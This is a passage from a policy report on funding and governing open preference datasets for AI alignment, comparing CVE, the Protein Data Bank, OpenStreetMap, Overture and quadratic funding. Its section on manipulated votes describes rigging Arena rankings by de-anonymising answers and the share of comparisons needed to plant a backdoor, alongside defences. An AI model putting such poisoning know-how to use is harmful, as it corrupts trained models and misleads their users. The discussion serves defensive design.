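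ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, took on more work within CVE. It announced that seven European numbering authorities had moved from MITRE's supervision to its own and that it had trained four new ones. This is closer to the PDB's regional partnership than to a rival list, because it spreads the work while everyone continues to use the same numbers.

CVE is useful only if a security flaw has the same number everywhere, so rival lists would be a serious problem. Preference datasets don't have this problem, since a developer can train on two of them at once. Their maintainers could leave a failing sponsor and start again elsewhere with less damage, although two weak projects competing for the same small grants might both fail.

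### More secure funding and a larger workload

CISA has kept control of the CVE programme. According to The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*, CISA published two documents setting out its plans and argued that CVE was a public good which private owners might run for the industry's benefit. In March 2026, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract so that it was no longer about to expire. Unnamed sources said the money now appeared to come from a protected line in CISA's budget. This makes a repeat of the 2025 funding crisis less likely, but the programme still depends on one government.

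Members of Congress have tried to give the CVE programme a firmer basis in law. Their proposed amendment to the annual defence bill would let unspent CVE money carry over from one financial year to the next. It would also put the programme formally under CISA and replace the present board of 21 full members and three liaisons with one of at most 15 members. CISA's director would appoint all but seven members but could dismiss members only for specific failings. The House of Representatives did not vote on the amendment that June because it rejected the rules for debating the whole bill. In August, officials warned that rigid rules could limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

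Beardsley thinks the programme needs a board with the authority to make its operator improve the records, but he worries that formal US control would encourage other countries to build their own systems. This dilemma would be worse for a state-funded feedback dataset, because governments care more about how chatbots discuss politics than about how a list numbers software flaws. Long-term public money would be safer if the law that provided it also left decisions about the dataset's contents to an independent board.

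AI tools are finding flaws increasingly fast. CVE had published more than 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 for the year. CISA responded that month with a plan to improve the data, but some specialists were unimpressed. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on software identifiers, said in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) that a growing share of new records lacked a machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said CISA could already measure many aspects of quality but did not publish the results. Secure funding has kept the list going, but funders need public measures of quality to know whether their money is improving it.

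### New philanthropic money for datasets

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced more than $125 million in grants to create and preserve open datasets for the life sciences. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that no single institution has enough reason or money to produce some of the most valuable datasets.

One of the projects the foundation is funding, OpenADMET, will measure how potential drugs behave in the body and hold competitions to predict the results. Another, CTD Commons, will try to obtain and publish existing regulatory files on abandoned drugs, which companies usually keep private. A third, at the University of North Carolina, will collect data on hundreds of tumours to help researchers design personalised cancer vaccines.

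The same amount would cover the main work of the PDB's American centre for more than 16 years at the 2023 level. At Meta's estimated price, it would buy over 20 million preference comparisons, about 15 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. A much smaller fund could keep a useful feedback dataset up to date.

It is unclear whether any funder has a comparable programme for alignment data. In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI systems should behave, but the projects were short. The British government's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, has more money, but it is meant to fund research, not maintain datasets.

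The OpenAI Foundation's own argument applies well to alignment data, but a grant from it would need stronger safeguards than one for cancer research. Developers would use the data to compare OpenAI's models with others, and the company would benefit if the data favoured how its models already behave. The foundation could reduce this risk by paying only part of the cost, alongside funders with no stake in an AI company, and by letting the dataset's curators choose the questions and annotators.

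## Institutions that could maintain open feedback data

The cases differ in who works, who pays and who decides, and nearly every combination has run into trouble.

| Case | Who works | Who pays | Who decides | Licence or access | What ended or threatened upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAssistant** | Volunteers | Donors of computing | Founders | Apache 2.0 | Nobody to take over moderation and servers |
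| **Arena** | Site visitors, company staff | Investors, AI companies | The company | Small share public | Promises that the company can rewrite |
| **HH-RLHF** | Paid crowdworkers | Anthropic | Anthropic | MIT | Sponsor released no newer data |
| **HelpSteer** | Paid annotators | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | CC BY | No schedule for renewal |
| **WildChat** | Chatbot users, Ai2 staff | Ai2 | Ai2 | ODC-By | Cost of answers, changing grants |
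| **compar:IA** | Site visitors, small state team | French state | Ministry and digital directorate | Etalab 2.0, with limits on training | Six-monthly reviews, budget cuts |
| **Common Voice** | Volunteers, small paid team | Mozilla, outside grants | Mozilla | CC0, plus website terms | Layoffs in 2020 |
| **Wikipedia** | Volunteer editors | Mostly small donors | Editors on content, Foundation on money | CC BY-SA | Fewer readers, costly crawlers |
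| **Stack Overflow** | Volunteer programmers | The company | The company | CC BY-SA | Chatbots, disputes over control |
| **OpenSSL before 2014** | A few developers | Donors, consulting clients | Developers | Open source | Too little money |
| **Protein Data Bank** | Paid curators | Public agencies, a charity | Regional centres under a charter | Free, no limits | Reliance on US grants for the main archive |
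| **TAIR** | Paid curators | Subscribers | A non-profit | Free after a year | Loss of its main grant |
| **CVE** | Numbering authorities, MITRE | US government | US government agency | Free | Contract that nearly lapsed |

The funders of Wikipedia, the Protein Data Bank and TAIR do not decide what the records contain, and all three projects are still up to date. This separation protects the contents from funders' influence, though three cases are too few to prove that it keeps a project going.

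### What a modest dataset would cost

A useful preference dataset could be much smaller than Arena's. The budget below covers two collection rounds a year, which together produce 20,000 pairs of answers, about half as many as NVIDIA's largest HelpSteer release.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgments** | 20,000 pairs, three people per pair, $6 a judgment | $360,000 |
| **Quarterly tests of whether the data is stale** | 1,600 judgments at $6 | $10,000 |
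| **Staff** | Four people at $150,000, including taxes and benefits | $600,000 |
| **Model access** | About 43,000 answers at 5 cents | $2,000 |
| **Privacy review** | Two reviewers, two minutes each per pair, $40 an hour | $53,000 |
| **Hosting and backups** | Flat allowance | $15,000 |
| **Legal work and accounts** | Flat allowance | $50,000 |
| **Reserve** | 10% of the items above | $109,000 |
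| **Total** | | **$1,199,000** |

The price of $6 comes from the 2023 estimate of what Meta paid its vendors, and the other figures are guesses. Specialists at $30 a judgment would raise the total to about $2.8 million. If volunteers supplied every judgment for free, the total at $6 a judgment would fall by only about a third, because half of it goes to staff. A public site with as many visitors as compar:IA would also have to pay for many more answers, about 900,000 a year, or $45,000 at the same price per answer.

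The $2,000 a year OpenSSL once received in donations would fund this dataset for less than a day. TAIR's early subscriptions would cover 72% of the annual budget, and Wikimedia Enterprise's 2024–25 profit would cover it three times. Arena takes in the equivalent of that budget in four or five days. The closest match to the budget is the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which about a dozen companies each promised $100,000 a year after Heartbleed. Money on this scale clearly exists, although the Initiative raised it only after an emergency.

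### An independent foundation with member dues

The independent body that Bai and colleagues imagined in 2022 could be funded by dues from companies that use its data. But a legal home alone does not bring in money. Future of Good's *How a new foundation wants to help non-profits lead the conversation* describes the Human Feedback Foundation, which Elena Yunusov launched in Toronto under the Linux Foundation. She hoped to fund open-source projects and help non-profits use AI. The Linux Foundation gave the new foundation no money, so she was applying for a grant from a partly government-funded programme.

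The Overture Maps Foundation, which publishes open map data, has done far better. The Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation Announces Overture Maps Foundation* lists the founders as Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and the navigation company TomTom. According to Overture's *Become a member*, a steering member pays $3 million a year and lends 20 full-time engineers, a total of about $6 million a year if each engineer costs $150,000. General members pay $300,000, so four could fund the whole feedback budget. Smaller contributors pay $3,000, and qualifying non-profits and governments pay nothing. Overture's *Announcements* (2026) reported 50 members in July, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and the foundation releases new data every month. Competitors will evidently pay to keep open data current if they all need it.

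Overture's drawback is that it sells influence. General members can join its working groups but not its steering committee, according to the Joint Development Foundation's membership agreement. The Overture Maps Foundation's *Who We Are* lists three people on that committee, from Amazon Web Services, TomTom and Microsoft. A feedback foundation with the same rules would let AI companies choose the questions that people use to judge their models. It could avoid this by capping each member's dues at a tenth of the budget and giving members seats only on a finance board. A separate board with nobody from an AI company would choose the questions and annotators.

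Companies might not pay without that influence. Overture's members all need the same road data, while each AI company mainly wants judgments of its own model. The foundation could therefore include every member's newest model in each round and release all the results to the public at the same time. A member would get some on-policy data for $100,000, much less than a vendor's smallest contracts. Half the places could go to other open models so that the dataset doesn't cover only members' models. The offer would probably attract mid-sized developers more than the largest companies, which already have feedback from their own customers.

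### A federation of public services

Five countries could cover the same budget for $240,000 each, and if one left, the others would each pay $300,000. France's work with Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania is a start. Each country would collect judgments in its own languages, use a shared format and keep a full copy of the combined data.

Governments have a conflict of interest in owning this kind of data because they care how chatbots discuss them. A ministry that disliked people's judgments of answers about immigration could quietly drop the topic. A charter like the Protein Data Bank's would make that harder if it had a joint board choose the questions and required each country to publish everything it collected, except private or dangerous material, and to give a year's notice before withdrawing. A government could still break the charter, but the other members would notice and have copies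 of the earlier data. The charter would do less to protect annotators in countries whose governments punish criticism, so the federation should admit only members that can guarantee their annotators' safety.

### A company bound to release data

A company can raise money and attract users faster than a foundation or a group of ministries, as Arena has shown, but its promises need to be enforceable. OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that volunteers edit, offers a model. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence and Legal FAQ* explains that the foundation has a contract with every contributor to license the map only under a specified open licence. The foundation can't sell anyone an exception, and changing to another open licence would require a vote of all active contributors. Arena had made no such contract, so it could rewrite its data policy.

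A company's contract would also need release dates, because a promise about the licence doesn't oblige the company to publish the next version. Even then, a bankrupt company can't fulfil its contract, and few contributors could afford to sue a company that broke one. An archive could solve much of this problem. The company would deposit its data there every month, and the archive would have permission to publish it after six months whether or not the company still agreed. Investors might pay somewhat less for a company with this obligation, but its customers mostly pay for early information, which it could still sell.

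*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes giving people an ownership stake or governance rights in return for their feedback. Shares would give people a reason to submit thousands of careless votes. Letting people with a record of good contributions vote on the company's data policy would be safer, and it would give contributors a say that Arena's voters have never had.

### A public assistant whose users contribute chats

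Public AI runs a free chatbot on models that public institutions have built, including Apertus, a fully open language model from Switzerland. Its Data Flywheel is a plan to let users publish chosen conversations. An early version of the project's questions and answers from Public AI set out four privacy tiers:

1. **Private:** users can hold temporary chats or delete their chats, and nothing leaves the app.
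2. **Aggregate only:** by default, chats stay private, but the project counts users and studies broad trends.
3. **Researcher access:** users can let approved partners analyse their saved chats without publishing them.
4. **Public contribution:** users can publish individual chats, with a licence and conditions for AI use.

A later draft from Public AI left researcher access out of the first launch, so that the team could concentrate on public sharing.

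Public AI's *The OpenWebUI Action MVP* describes a button inside the chat program that lets users submit a chat without learning the version-control tools behind it. Users see a preview of exactly what will become public. Software looks for email addresses and financial numbers, and reviewers can ask for changes or reject the chat. Accepted chats join a dataset on Hugging Face. Users can appear under their username, a pseudonym or "anonymous". A pseudonym stays the same over time, which helps reviewers recognise reliable contributors but also lets readers connect everything that person has shared.

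This is a much more careful form of consent than a single checkbox on entering a website, but it will produce less data. If users shared 1% of their chats, the service would need two million chats to collect 20,000. The users who chose to share would be unusual, and a shared chat does not show which of two answers was better. Public AI could ask for that judgment by occasionally showing two answers, much as Arena does with every question. Even a small collection would be valuable if it came from normal chatbot use, which special voting sites capture poorly.

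The licences need simplifying too. Each user picks a licence and a machine-readable preference, and the default preference asks developers not to train on the data unless they give credit. Nothing physically stops developers from ignoring these preferences, but those who respect them would have to sort the dataset chat by chat, so a few standard bundles would be easier to use.

*Ethics and Compliance*, from the same project, warns that deleted chats can survive in outside copies and that developers may already have trained models on those chats. It also predicts that dangerous or offensive contributions will be a continuing burden for maintainers.

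The assistant depends on donated computing. Public AI has said that its free service uses a lot of it, as OpenAssistant's chatbot did, and Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced more than 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries. Current AI, an international partnership that launched its own assistant on Apertus, may become a larger sponsor. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that the partnership aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI's assistant lets users delete all their data with one click. It would be a good place for users to share data voluntarily, provided the budget for feedback were separate from the much larger cost of running a chatbot.

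Researcher access resembles an idea from a white paper by the Open Source Initiative and the think tank Open Future. The Open Source Initiative's *Reimagining data for Open Source AI* summarises the idea as a move from open data to "data commons", which balance openness with the rights and needs of everyone involved. It proposes data stewards, ways for people to signal how others may use their data, and work on compensation. Stewards could protect private chats that nobody should publish. But outsiders can't copy a collection that a steward controls, so they can't continue it if the steward fails. Controlled access therefore suits sensitive material, but ordinary comparisons should stay public.

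### Paid early access, then open release

Subscriptions like TAIR's could also fund the budget if 24 developers each paid $50,000 to get new comparisons three months before everyone else. The maintainers would have to keep collecting data to retain their subscribers, whereas a one-off grant pays for a single release.

The comparisons might already be a poor match for the newest models by the time the public received them. But without the subscriptions, there might be no new comparisons. Public-interest researchers could also get immediate access for audits.

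Subscribers would probably ask for longer delays over time, and a project short of money would be tempted to agree. An archive with an automatic release date would remove that temptation. The project is also unlikely to attract 24 developers as subscribers, since they have alternatives. Early access therefore looks better as a supplement to a foundation's dues than as a replacement.

### How a share-alike licence protected OpenStreetMap

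OpenStreetMap has stayed open since 2004, even though some of the world's largest companies use and edit it. Its Open Database License has a share-alike condition, so a company cannot publish a better version of the map data under a closed licence. A company that uses its changes only internally does not have to share them.

Companies began to hire their own OpenStreetMap editors in about 2014. In *Corporate Editors in the Evolving Landscape of OpenStreetMap*, Anderson, Sarkar and Palen (2019) identified 954 accounts at ten companies, including Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. These editors changed 1.7 million features in 2015 and 9.9 million in 2018. In the areas where they worked, other people still edited nearly 70% of the features, but less than 30% of the road network.

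Companies publish lists of their editors, but the lists are scattered over many websites. Veselovsky, Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained a model to recognise corporate editors by habits such as working from nine to five on weekdays (*An Automated Approach to Identifying Corporate Editing*, 2022). They estimated that companies' share of all edits rose from about 5% in 2018 to nearly 20% in 2021. The true share may be a little lower, because the model also counted some United Nations staff and regular humanitarian mappers as corporate editors.

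The companies' interests shaped which parts of the map grew, but the companies do not seem to have driven volunteers away. HeiGIT's *New paper “Corporate Mapping in OpenStreetMap”* summarises a 2025 study that looked closely at the United Arab Emirates, Colombia, Vietnam and Mexico. The study found no consistent evidence that corporate editing discouraged other mappers. Companies' edits have fallen since 2021, even though more companies take part.

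Four large companies set up Overture in December 2022. One participant in the forum thread *Who Really Owns OpenStreetMap?* argued that they did this because OpenStreetMap's licence made a normal takeover impossible. This is plausible but hard to prove, since the companies also wanted a common format and the freedom to set their own priorities. Corporate editing began to fall before Overture existed, so Overture can't have started the decline. Overture uses some OpenStreetMap data, which stays under the share-alike licence, but much of its other data has looser terms.

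The licence therefore kept the map open, but it couldn't make companies contribute money and engineers to the community's project. Similarly, nobody could publish a closed version of a share-alike feedback dataset, but a group of AI companies could still found a better-funded rival that they controlled.

### Whether share-alike terms reach a trained model

AI companies rarely republish the comparisons they train on. They release a model, or only provide access to one, so share-alike terms matter much less if the terms cover only the data.

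OpenStreetMap has an unusually clear rule on how its licence applies to models trained on its data. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2019-04-11* (2019) records a proposal to treat a training set as a derived database and the model as a "produced work", the category that also covers printed maps. The foundation's *OpenStreetMap Attribution Guideline* (2021) requires developers to offer a substantial training set on open terms if they use it publicly, and to credit OpenStreetMap in the model's documentation. The licence doesn't cover the model's predictions unless they recreate a substantial part of the map. One critic on the mailing list, in *Attribution guideline update*, thought everything such a model produces should be share-alike.

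The licence may require more than the guideline's short section suggests. Anyone who publishes a produced work must, on request, supply the altered database behind it or a way to recreate it. If a model counts as a produced work, a developer who corrected a share-alike preference dataset and released a model trained on it would have to share the corrections, which would be valuable to maintainers. But the developer could keep its own comparisons in a separate database, which the licence does not cover. The foundation's guidelines also have no formal legal force.

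Creative Commons licences are weaker here because they apply only where copyright does. Creative Commons advises cautious developers who train a model on share-alike works to use the same licence if they release the model publicly. The law may not require this, since many countries allow some AI training without permission. Copyright may not cover a bare vote for one of two answers at all.

*Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* describes two options for the Creative Commons community. The community could accept the exceptions for training, which would leave share-alike with little effect on AI. Or it could reserve its rights under European law and let developers train only if they pass the share-alike terms on with their models. The second option would need a chain of contracts that a volunteer project would struggle to enforce against developers around the world.

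Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* recommends the most flexible licence that meets a creator's goals, because a stricter one may hinder people without stopping AI companies. This advice is sensible for most feedback data, since developers often combine dozens of preference datasets and conflicting share-alike terms would make that harder. A permissive licence, public copies and a binding contract with the maintainer would protect users better than share-alike terms that nobody can enforce.

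### Quadratic funding

Foundations and governments that want to support several datasets have to choose between them. Quadratic funding lets many small donors guide the choice. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

funding = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)²

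The square roots of one hundred $1 gifts add up to 100. Squaring that sum gives $10,000, so the project receives the donors' $100 plus $9,900 from a sponsor's matching fund. A single $100 gift has a square root of 10, which squares back to $100, so the matching fund adds nothing.

The formula is meant to correct free-riding. A donor normally ignores the benefit that a gift brings to everyone else. With 100 equal donors, an extra cent from one of them brings the project about a dollar, so each has roughly the incentive they would have if they counted the whole group's benefit. This works only if a sponsor is willing to pay the full amount the formula produces.

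Because no sponsor has unlimited money, Gitcoin, a platform that has used the method for open-source software since 2019, divides a fixed pool. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) puts a typical pool at $50,000 to $200,000, and managers check which projects may take part. Gitcoin (2026) reports that 290 projects in a late 2024 round shared about $1.4 million in matching money and $294,972 in gifts. Luz reports in *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* that 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 64 projects in two rounds in October 2025, and the sponsor added $300,000.

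The average project in those two rounds got about $5,300, including gifts. *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* lists matching limits of $10,000 per project in one round and $15,000 in the other. Even the higher limit would cover less than five days of the feedback budget. Quadratic funding is thus a poor way to raise money, though it can divide what a sponsor provides. Gitcoin has also had financial trouble. It dissolved its grants business in mid-2025 and says it has run on minimal resources since. Its last round of that year distributed more than $1.8 million, but Gitcoin lists quadratic funding as only one of several methods used in that round.

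The formula also rewards cheating. A person who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts turns $100 of funding into $10,000. Real people can also collude, and *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) works through the simplest case. Suppose two project owners have $100 each. If each supports only their own project, each gets $100 back. If they agree to give $50 to both projects, each project receives (√50 + √50)², or $200. An owner who keeps the agreement when the other breaks it gets back only $50, so small conspiracies require trust. Larger ones can stay profitable even when some members drop out.

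Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl recommend checking identities, auditing small groups that give large sums and imposing heavy fines. They consider collusion the harder problem, because members of a real community of supporters also know one another and agree on what to fund. A sponsor of feedback datasets could use quadratic funding for small experiments, such as collecting feedback in a new language for the first time, but salaries need a commitment of several years.

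### Ostrom's principles, applied to feedback data

In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom listed eight features that long-lasting shared resources tended to have. A feedback project can apply most of them to the people who produce the data, but applying them to the people who use it is much harder because users can stay anonymous and copying is free.

**Clear boundaries.** The communities Ostrom studied knew who could use a shared resource. Anyone can use an open dataset, and restricting use would defeat its purpose. Its maintainers can still define who may change the data and vote on the rules.

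**Rules that suit local conditions.** In a good irrigation system, farmers who receive more water do more of the maintenance. A feedback project can ask large developers to pay more, but the licence lets them use the data whether or not they pay. The project can more easily adapt its collection rules to local conditions, for example by letting Danish speakers write the Danish questions.

Contributors with accounts can elect representatives to give them a say in the institution that maintains the data. Visitors to compar:IA have no accounts, so the site would need an optional register for people who want a vote. The millions of people who talk to models trained on the data are also affected, but no register could include them all.

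A public log can show every change to the data, but use of the data is almost impossible to monitor, because people can rarely tell from a finished model what its developer trained it on.

**Graduated penalties.** Maintainers can warn careless contributors, then give their judgments less weight, then suspend their accounts. But an anonymous contributor can come back under another name. A company that breaks the terms might lose early access or its place on a board, but it keeps its copy of the data.

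**Cheap ways to settle disputes.** An online panel that decides disputes by a set deadline would meet this principle. It would have to explain its decisions publicly, because unexplained decisions did much of the damage at Stack Overflow.

The right to organise requires outside authorities to let the community make its own rules. A project inside a company or ministry has this right only while its owner permits it, which is a strong argument for a separate legal body.

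Language groups can run their own collections within a larger federation. This suits feedback data well because each group can build its dataset without waiting for the others.

Open feedback data therefore can't rely on the mutual enforcement that sustained many of the fisheries and canals Ostrom studied. It needs either public money or a way to get users to pay voluntarily, such as offering early access or a place for their own model.

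### Manipulated votes

A popular feedback dataset would be worth attacking. Companies could use it to promote their own models, and political groups could use it to change how chatbots discuss an issue. In 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, including members of Arena's team, showed in a simulation that about a thousand votes could change a model's place in Arena's ranking. Although Arena's votes are blind, the researchers could identify which model had written an answer with more than 95% accuracy.

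Voting formulas can make this worse. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) studied online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. Some have considered counting the square root of each member's tokens, to limit the power of the rich. An attacker with 100 tokens would then have 10 votes from one account, but could get 100 votes by splitting the tokens among 100 accounts. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the average cost of matching the honest voters was about $300 million under ordinary token voting and $74,900 under the square-root formula. The researchers assumed that honest members would not turn out in greater numbers to stop the attack, but the gap is so large that higher turnout probably would not stop it. A feedback project should avoid such formulas unless it knows that each account belongs to a different person.

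Random assignment is a better defence. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor required control of about 5% of the comparisons. On a site where visitors choose what to judge and one vote settles each pair, an attacker needs only 5% of the votes. If maintainers instead assign three people to each pair at random and use the majority's choice, attackers would have to make up about 13.5% of the annotators to reverse 5% of the results, assuming honest annotators always agree. Honest people often disagree, so the real threshold is lower, but the attack is still harder than on the open site.

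Identity checks would stop many fake accounts, but they would also deter people who want to ask private or political questions. A project could run both an anonymous public site and a smaller panel of paid annotators whose identities it has checked. If the two groups' judgments of the same answers suddenly diverged, maintainers would know which votes to investigate. They should move suspicious votes to a separate public file instead of deleting them.

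### Who settles disputes over values

When people disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, the dataset should keep all their judgments, as Meta's Community Alignment does. Developers who need a single answer would then have to choose one and take responsibility for the choice.

Somebody still has to decide which questions to ask, whom to pay for answers and what is too dangerous to publish. Funders have interests of their own, and staff are few and often alike. A vote among contributors would favour the most active, and OpenAssistant's most active contributors had a large influence on its data. A panel chosen by lot would be fairer. Half its members would come from the contributors and half from the public in the countries the dataset covers. Paying 24 members $300 a day for five days a year would cost $36,000, about a third of the budget's reserve. The panel would publish its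 reasons and any dissent, and new members would take over each year.

Some groups would still reject the panel's choices. They could copy the data and ask their own questions, but they would have to fund the next round themselves.
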